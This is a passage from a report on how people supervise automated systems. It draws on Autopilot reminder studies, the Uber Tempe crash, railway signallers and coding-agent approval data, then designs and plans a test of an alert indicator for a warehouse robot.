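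Drivers did not become more attentive by any of the study's other measures either. Mueller and colleagues recorded drivers' behavior from ten seconds before each reminder until ten seconds after it. Around silent reminders, the share of time with no hand on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The shares of time spent on activities unrelated to driving and spent looking somewhere other than the road or the screen were each 9 points higher.

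The reminder to watch the road also drew drivers' eyes away from it and towards the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a silent reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards, so on average they watched the road no more after the reminder than before.

These measurements cover only a small part of each trip. At 60 miles per hour, 331 reminders of three seconds each, with ten seconds on either side, take up about an eighth of the time needed to drive 1,000 miles. The drivers may have watched the road well during the other seven-eighths. They were also getting used to a new car, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have been even less attentive without the reminders.

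Mueller and colleagues see the fall in escalations as evidence that safeguards can shape what drivers do. That is a fair reading, but the drivers learned to turn the wheel because the cars rewarded it. The president of IIHS made the same point in the public summary, saying that people will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

Drivers did not always take in the message, even when Autopilot gave its strongest response and locked them out. It did so 16 times, nine of them in the first week and one in the last. On five of those trips, the driver later tried to switch it back on, in two cases two seconds after the lockout, although the screen had said that it was unavailable for the rest of the drive. Twelve of the 16 lockouts involved the same driver, so the decline mostly reflects a change in one person's behavior.

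### The Autopilot recall

While these drivers were learning to manage their reminders, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was examining 16 collisions in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Data from 11 of the crashes showed that no driver had taken evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the collision, so a driver who checked its status before then would have found it still engaged.

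NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence through the amount of driving it did and how easy it was to switch on, but that its controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. In December 2023, Tesla issued recall 23V-838, which covered about two million vehicles. On two models, Tesla enlarged the text of the attention reminder and moved it higher on the screen, closer to the driver's line of sight. It also increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, tightened the attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

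Larger text should help drivers who don't notice the reminder. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, which used software from before the recall, nearly all the silent reminders ended before the car made a sound, so drivers were already noticing most of them. Their behavior between reminders was the larger problem. The suspension is more likely to change that behavior, because it penalizes repeated inattention even if the driver eventually answers every alert.

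Within five months of the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the changes were adequate, after 20 crashes in cars that already had them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sorts these crashes into three types. Nine cars hit something in their path, six lost grip on the road, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

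In crashes of this last type, the driver may be wrong about which mode the car is in. The car keeps its speed and feels much the same as before, but nobody is steering. Tesla's remedy was a setting that turns off automatic steering and speed control together, so that the car slows enough for the driver to notice without looking at the screen. The tilting car in Wald's motorway studies also gave drivers a cue they could feel. But owners of existing Teslas had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on themselves.

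NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall. The test covered only timing, so it doesn't show whether drivers notice the larger text sooner. A count of 20 crashes also can't show whether the recall reduced the crash rate, because the rate depends on how far people drove with and without the changes. NHTSA asked Tesla for those distances, along with weekly counts of warnings.

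Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported in September that a member of Congress had called on the regulator to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal crashes in which federal filings listed one of the two systems as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from partly redacted records. A record that a system was engaged doesn't show whether it caused the crash, whether a reminder was on the screen, or whether the driver had just answered one.

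### The test car in Tempe

Unlike private drivers, who use automation for convenience and have other things on their minds, the safety operator in an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was paid to watch. She was behind the wheel on the night of 18 March 2018 when the car, which was driving itself, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

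The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency, leaving that to the operator.

The NTSB's preliminary report recorded no faults or diagnostic messages at the time of the crash. A lamp showing whether the system was working would therefore have been green and, in a narrow sense, correct. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. At 39 miles per hour, it travelled about 3.5 metres in that time.

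A display of the software's changing classifications could have shown the operator that it was uncertain, but she would have had to look up to see it, and then she would have done better to look at the road. A sound might have brought her eyes back to the road. Whether she would still have responded after months of such sounds depends on how often the software triggered them by reclassifying harmless objects, since people learn to discount alarms that are usually false.

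The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction, but also Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from a camera facing the operator. Those recordings could have shown whether operators were watching the road, which no dashboard indicator would have revealed.

### Railway signallers who seldom intervene

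Long experience can also teach people where a machine is likely to fail. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports interviews with 103 Tesla users about when they or the car switched the automation off. By keyword count, there were 138 mentions of drivers taking over because they expected the automation to fail, and 19 of the car switching it off because the driver wasn't paying enough attention. The users came from online Tesla communities, where people may be more interested in the technology than most drivers and less ready to describe their own lapses. Still, many evidently had firm ideas about where not to trust the automation.

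Railway signallers provide better evidence about experienced supervisors, because researchers have watched them at work. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British signallers in 90-minute sessions and recorded every five seconds what each was doing. All had at least five years' experience with Automated Route Setting, software that sets routes for trains according to the timetable. Signallers monitor the software and can set a route before it does or stop it from acting on a stretch of track. The software doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it.

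On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening, and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea. But one spent 16% of the session monitoring and another spent 73%. Signallers differed greatly even at the same workstation at the same time of day, when the trains were almost identical.

The signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the software and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to agree that they felt certain it would cope with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to, which sounds like complacency.

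The observations don't show that the signallers were complacent. Complacency requires monitoring below some standard, and signallers who monitored little reported no more trust than those who monitored a lot. Signallers who seldom intervened may have known which decisions would turn out well and left those alone. The way the signallers watched also suggests skill. They sat up and studied the screens in short spells, mostly between interventions, and sat back when less was happening. No one spent more than five minutes at a stretch on other things.

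But the study can't establish that the signallers who seldom intervened were skilled either. Balfe and colleagues did not count delayed trains or the poor routing decisions that a signaller let pass, so these signallers may have accepted worse results. Nobody tested how well they understood the software. They were more likely than the others to agree that the software gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it doesn't show its next route. Perhaps people who like the software rate everything about it more highly, including their own understanding of it.

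The comparison is also small, with eight people in the low group and five in the high one. Testing 19 statements against three kinds of activity would produce about three significant differences by chance, and the study found nine. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than the other, so a person's rate in a single session may not be typical. Researchers could separate skill from complacency by asking signallers to predict the software's next route and comparing the delays on their lines. A signaller who predicts well and has few delays has good reason to intervene rarely.

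### Approving a software agent's steps

Software agents provide records of supervision on a much larger scale. A coding agent writes and runs programs for a user, and may ask permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The user can approve each step or switch on automatic approval, and can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied use of the company's own agent, Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times.

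The changes in approvals and interruptions are probably connected, though approvals alone might suggest that experience makes people careless, and interruptions alone might suggest the opposite. A user who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she has turned the requests off, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. More interruptions may therefore mean that she has changed how she controls the agent, without watching it more closely.

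The Claude Code figures concern approval prompts, which halt the agent until the user responds. A robot with a green lamp keeps moving whether or not anyone looks at it, so the figures can't show whether people stop noticing a lamp or whether a better display would hold their attention. They also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

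The comparison shows that people can intervene less at one point without supervising less overall. A warehouse manager who saw that a worker had stopped opening the camera view would want to know whether she now walks past the robot instead. For both the agent and the robot, it would be more informative to record the mistakes that people had a chance to stop and how many they let through.

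## Designing an indicator and testing whether it helps

The designer of a new indicator has no data yet on which faults its users will miss, so she has to rely on earlier experiments. Some designs did better than others in those experiments, but nearly every choice had a drawback.

### When nothing is wrong

In an Airbus cockpit, the lights on the overhead panel are normally out. A lit one means that something is faulty or not in its usual setting. Pilots call this convention the dark cockpit. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for makers of large aircraft, similarly advises that only abnormal conditions the crew need to know about should set off an alert. The FAA rules out green even for the mildest alerts, because green usually means normal.

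Under this convention, the panel stays dark when all is well, so any light gives the operator new information. This also helps the many men who confuse red with green, because they can still tell a lit lamp from a dark one. But a dark panel can also mean that the sensors have missed a fault or that the panel itself is not working.

The dark cockpit convention applies only to alerts, however. Pilots can still see their airspeed, altitude and heading, all of which keep changing. A warehouse that copied the convention without providing anything else would leave the packing worker with nothing to look at.

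For her robot, a reasonable compromise is to drop the green lamp, keep the alert panel dark, and show a small live camera picture in the corner of her order screen. Dropping the lamp and keeping the panel dark fits Yanco's advice to give feedback only when a robot is failing. The picture is raw data that changes whenever the robot moves, and it covers some of the failures that the robot can't detect. But it takes up space and may draw her eyes away from her packing. It may also fail to help, since people missed faults even on gauges laid over their steering task, so a site that chooses this design ought to test it.

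Battery charge and distance to an obstacle still deserve a continuous gauge, because they drift towards a limit.

### Showing what the robot has actually done

A "stopped" message should depend on measured movement, to avoid the mistake of the Three Mile Island valve light. If the robot's position is still changing two seconds after the software sends a stop command, the display should show a separate alert. The extra sensor costs money and can fail, but if it does, the two signals will usually differ, which is better than having a single signal that is wrong.

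A machine can also be on without working. In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2018) reviewed the displays of cars that steer themselves within a lane. The most basic display shows whether the system is on. A better one also shows whether the car can detect the lane markings it needs, but most drivers won't look for this because they assume the system will work if it is on. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the system was on but not working properly. Carsten and Martens thought that a driver who was watching the road, as drivers should, would notice such a slight change only by chance.

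They were also sceptical of showing everything. Tesla's display drew the surrounding vehicles and lane markings in detail, so the driver could see what the car had detected. To find a vehicle the car had missed, she had to compare the display with the road, but looking at the display took her eyes off the road. They judged the display better suited to building trust than to preparing her to intervene.

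A more detailed display would not help with a robot in the wrong aisle either, because it would still show the location the robot had wrongly calculated. With a printed tag at the entrance to each aisle and a separate scanner to read it, the software could check the map against the tags. The site would have to keep the tags clean and replace them when it moved the shelves, but the software would now set off an alert for a fault that the indicator could not show before.

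### When the indicator itself fails

Suppose a red fault lamp burns out at random about once in 20,000 hours of use, and the robot runs for 2,000 hours and has 20 faults a year. If nobody tests the lamp during the year, the chance that it is dead averages about 5%, so roughly one of the 20 faults will go unsignalled. If the worker presses a test button at the start of every eight-hour shift, the chance falls to about 0.02%, or one unsignalled fault in 250 years.

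An indicator's test button checks only the lamp and its wiring. The lamp can light even if the fault detector has failed, so a complete test has to create a fault, for example by lifting one wheel off the floor so that it spins.

The FAA expects manufacturers to analyse the failure of a system together with the failure of its alert, and to look for any single failure that could cause both. In a warehouse robot, an obvious candidate is a crash of a computer that both steers the robot and controls its lamp. The crash can stop the robot in a doorway and leave the lamp showing whatever it showed before. A separate timer on the worker's bench avoids this. The robot sends the timer a short message every second, and if the messages stop, the timer changes the display.

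The timer itself causes nuisance alerts when the wireless network drops out. If three-second gaps happen ten times a shift but 20-second gaps only once a month, the screen could grey out the camera picture after three seconds and sound a tone after 20. The picture must not simply freeze, because a frozen view of a clear aisle suggests that the aisle is still clear, and showing the time of the last update beside it helps only people who read the time.

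Some internal failures don't need an alert. In the FAA's example, losing one of several sensors may not concern the pilots, but losing the only one does. The robot could record a failed wheel sensor in its maintenance log if a second one still works.

### Grading alerts by urgency and likelihood

Aviation alerts differ by urgency. A warning calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response. According to the US Department of Transportation (2013), a caution calls for immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory is for something the crew should know about and may have to act on. Warnings are red and cautions amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. An advisory can be purely visual, placed where the crew regularly scan.

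A likelihood alarm grades how probable a fault is, not how urgent it is, and the two can conflict. A flat battery may be certain but harmless for an hour, while even a faint sign that the robot is stuck across a fire door may justify going to check at once.

Multiplying the probability of a fault by the harm it would do gives the expected harm. In the earlier example, answering a weaker alert saved, on average, only about as much time as the one-minute walk took. If a robot blocking the fire door did ten times as much harm, each walk would save almost ten minutes on average, so the same weak evidence would justify an audible alert near the door.

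Sounding weak alerts near the door adds little noise. The detector gives about ten weak alerts in 1,000 minutes, so if the robot spends 2% of its time near the door, one will sound there about every 83 hours of running. The rule does make the indicator more complex. The worker may wonder why the same fault triggers a sound in one place and not in another, so the message should name the place.

Every alert should also link directly to the evidence for it. In the chemical plant experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them. One key could enlarge the camera view and show the moment that triggered the alert beside the live picture, so that the worker can judge a fault that has already cleared. The same key has to work when there is no alert, so that the worker can just as easily check for faults the indicator has missed.

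### The warehouse robot's indicator

These choices give the following indicator for the packing bench.

| Situation | What the worker sees and hears | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Dark alert panel; small live camera picture | Nothing |
| Weak sign of a fault | A line of text beside the picture, no sound | Slight mismatch between wheel turns and movement |
| Strong sign of a fault, or a weak one near the fire door | Amber light and tone, with the place named | Larger mismatch, or the robot's location |
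| Robot still moving after a stop command | Red light and spoken message | Command compared with measured movement |
| Robot in an unexpected aisle | Amber light and tone | Aisle tag compared with map |
| Lost contact | Greyed-out picture, then a tone | Timer at the bench |

A light on the robot's body could use the same colours for people on the floor, provided that they mean the same thing elsewhere on the site. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly explaining any departures to existing users. Consistency may be difficult on a site where machines already there follow IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It uses red for emergencies, yellow for abnormal conditions, blue for conditions that require the operator to act, green for normal conditions and white for neutral ones. The MiR250 shows a wavering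 white light when it is waiting for a person, and a worker used to the standard's colours could easily read that as unimportant.

The indicator still can't signal every fault. A shelf leaning at a dangerous angle, for example, may not affect the wheels or the tags, so a person would notice it only by looking at the camera picture.

### What the rules require

The FAA's guidance, which FAA records list as still active, describes one acceptable way of meeting a binding rule, and a manufacturer can propose another. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013), the rule requires alerts to help the crew identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do, to be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, and to go away when the condition ends. The last requirement matters for trust, because people who see an alert outlast its cause learn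 that alerts can be out of date.

The FAA also wants manufacturers to minimise false and nuisance alerts. Pilots must be able to silence a faulty alert, but not so easily that they do it out of habit. If they switch off an alert in advance for an unusual manoeuvre, the cockpit must clearly show that it is off. A warehouse could adopt this last rule at almost no cost. If a worker mutes the robot during a noisy repair, the word "muted" should stay on the screen until she turns the sound back on.

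The safety standards ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots, are chiefly about preventing injury, through measures such as detecting people and stopping safely. Neither sets a minimum rate at which a busy supervisor must notice silent failures, so a robot can meet its standard even if nobody reads its status light.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers cars that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to inform the driver, monitor her hands and where she is looking, and escalate its warnings if she seems disengaged. Monitoring her eyes makes it harder to avoid warnings by nudging the wheel, as drivers in the Autopilot study learned to do. But a driver can look at the road without taking it in, and a camera cannot show for certain whether she is paying attention.

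Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since Skitka's students missed about as many unannounced events after hearing about such errors. A paragraph on automation bias in a manufacturer's manual might satisfy a reader of the article without helping anyone detect missed faults.

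The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

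Machinery was among the most disputed subjects in the negotiations. Caroli (2026) recounts in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to take machinery and several other product groups out of the Act and put AI requirements into the laws for each sector. A robot maker should check whether the AI in its robot counts as high-risk at all, and should check the amended annexes before assuming that Article 14 applies directly to its product.

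### Planting failures on purpose

Airport security screeners have long had the same problem as the packing worker, because they may go for years without seeing a bomb. Threat image projection is software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The screener responds as she would to a real threat, and then learns from the software that the item was artificial. This lets the airport measure each screener's detection rate, which it could never do with real bombs.

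Laboratory work explains why the pictures might also help people keep detecting targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several remedies failed, but that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection afterwards.

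A screener has to decide about every bag, though, whereas the packing worker decides nothing unless she chooses to look. Two experiments with automation come closer to her case. In the Berlin study by Bahner and colleagues, students whose training included faults that the automation missed were much better at finding the first such fault in the main session. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, people took back the job of watching the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and they detected more of the automation's failures once it resumed. These results make planted failures worth trying, though they don't show that the practice would keep a warehouse worker alert for a year.

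The earlier calculation suggests how much staged failures might change her checking. With an indicator that announces 90% of failures, the robot has one unannounced failure in 1,000 hours, and the best interval between looks is about 45 minutes. If the site also stages an unannounced failure every 40 hours, she faces 26 in 1,000 hours. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so she has reason to look about five times as often, or every nine minutes. This assumes she minds missing a staged failure as much as a real one. The extra looks also take time from her packing.

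The manager could also use staged failures to measure how well people supervise, since natural failures are too rare for this. If each of 12 workers gets one staged failure a week, the manager will have 48 results after four weeks. If the workers find 36 of them, the detection rate is 75%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a serious decline.

In a staged failure, the robot should actually go to the wrong aisle while its alert panel stays dark. A doctored camera picture would be easier to arrange but would hide the real floor from the worker. Someone else has to watch the robot throughout and stop the exercise if a real fault occurs, and no one should stage a blockage at a real fire door. The timing and type of failure need to vary so that workers don't learn to expect a particular failure at a particular time. They also need to respond to every failure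 as if it were real and hear only afterwards that it was staged. Otherwise they could learn to assume that a real emergency is a drill.

### A worked example with one failure

Repeated failures change how people watch a machine, so an experiment on supervising a reliable one can include only one failure. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) used a simulated air traffic control task in which automation detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft, but failed to deal with only one. Instructions led some participants to expect constant reliability and others to expect it to vary, and the failure came when they expected reliability to be either high or low.

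Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. Their trust rose over the session until the failure, and was higher when they expected high reliability. Automation reduced their reported workload, but they did no better on the tasks they still had to do themselves, and they felt less engaged. The last two findings suggest that supervisors may not put the effort they save into something useful.

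Nobody had seen the automation fail before the measured event, so the design separates what people had been told from what they had experienced. The result also adds to the Berlin finding that a general warning had little effect, because Bowden and colleagues' participants had information about when failure was more likely, which gives a person a reason to look at a particular time. A message such as "wet floor, robot less reliable here" might work the same way.

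### Testing the warehouse indicator

A test of the warehouse indicator could use the same design with a different comparison. It would randomly assign workers to three groups. One would have no indicator, one would have a continuous display (a green lamp that changes when the software detects a fault), and one would have an exception-based alert that stays dark until the software detects a fault. All three could open the same camera view with one key. The small live picture needs its own comparison later, because adding it to one group would make it impossible to tell whether the picture or the indicator had made the difference.

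All participants pack orders throughout, at a realistic pace, because people who have only one thing to monitor often do it well. Their pay depends on how many orders they pack and how many failures they find. The experimenter tells all three groups that the robot can fail, and tells those with an indicator that the indicator may miss a fault. The experimenter doesn't demonstrate a missed fault, because seeing one would change how participants check.

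The robot then runs without trouble for at least an hour, because detection had already declined within half an hour in Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure study. Several ordinary shifts would be better, but far more expensive. After that, the robot fails twice, once with a signal from the indicator and once without.

The two failures must be equally easy to see on camera. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of older research on detecting failures, concludes from one set of results that how conspicuous a failure is strongly affects whether people notice it. The researchers could show both failures to people who have no other task, then adjust the failures until they are equally easy to find. It would also help to swap the failures within each group, so that the indicator announces a blocked aisle and misses a wrong aisle for one half, and does the reverse for the other.

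The order of the failures matters too. Someone who has just found one failure will probably watch more closely for the next, and someone who has just had a correct alert may trust the indicator more. Only the first failure gives a comparison free of these effects. Most participants should encounter the unannounced failure first, because it is harder to study, and a smaller number should encounter the announced one first. Researchers should still record the second failure as evidence of what people learn.

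#### What to measure

The main result is whether each person finds the failure within a time fixed in advance, say five minutes. Eye tracking and a log of camera key presses help explain the misses. Someone who watched the lamp but never opened the camera has let the lamp replace checking. Someone who looked at neither has stopped monitoring. Someone who opened the camera on the misplaced robot but kept packing saw the failure without recognizing it. Each kind of miss calls for a different design change.

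Eye trackers are awkward to wear for a whole shift. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) estimated attention from the direction of a person's head, adjusting it by ten degrees to approximate the line of sight. This might be enough to tell whether a worker is facing the robot or her bench, but not which part of a screen she is looking at.

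The test needs a separate measure of trust. To estimate trust from behaviour, Campagna and colleagues trained software to predict which of two robot movements a person would prefer. It was more than 80% accurate, using signs such as where the person looked and how quickly she reacted. This could help a robot adapt to its user, but researchers who inferred trust from how often a worker looked at the robot could not then test whether trust made her look less.

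Researchers should ask people for a short trust rating about ten minutes before the first failure and again at the end. Questions about trust can remind people to check the robot, so the early rating should be mixed with questions about workload and tiredness. The researchers could also give the early rating to only half of each group to see whether it changes people's behaviour. They should count the orders packed and the times people stopped a robot that was working properly, because a display that makes everyone suspicious would raise detection but might slow the work or cause too many needless stops to be worth having.

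### How many people the test needs

With one failure per person, each participant contributes a single yes or no. To compare two groups that detect shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of failures, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of the stated size if it exists (80% power). For detection rates of 50% and 75%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 and the squared difference is 0.0625, so *n* is about 55.

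Three groups allow three comparisons, and each comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39, which increases the number of participants required.

| Detection rates compared | People per group, one comparison | People per group, three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 95% | 12 | 16 |
| 50% and 75% | 55 | 74 |
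| 60% and 75% | 150 | 199 |

The top row might describe an announced failure, which nearly everyone with an indicator should find. The formula is rough for groups this small, so 20 people would be safer than 16. If, in each group, 74 people face the unannounced failure first and 20 face the announced one first, the test needs 282 people in total.

Few warehouses have that many packers, and few laboratories have run studies of robot supervision on that scale. A smaller test can easily mislead. With 15 people per group, researchers would miss a real difference between 50% and 75% about seven times in ten, and might report that the indicator did no harm. Even with 55 per group, if two groups both had results near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 19 percentage points either way. Several sites could pool their results if each had all three groups and used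 the same failures.

Suppose the test finds that people without an indicator detect 75% of failures. With the indicator, they detect 95% of the failures it announces but only 50% of the others. If it announces 90% of failures in service, the overall detection rate rises from 75% to 90.5%. In every 100 failures, people detect 18 more of the announced ones and 2.5 fewer of the rest. The indicator is worth installing unless an unannounced failure does, on average, more than about seven times as much harm as an announced one. The difference could be that large for a robot that sometimes leaves a shelf leaning over an aisle, so the site would have to estimate the harm before deciding.
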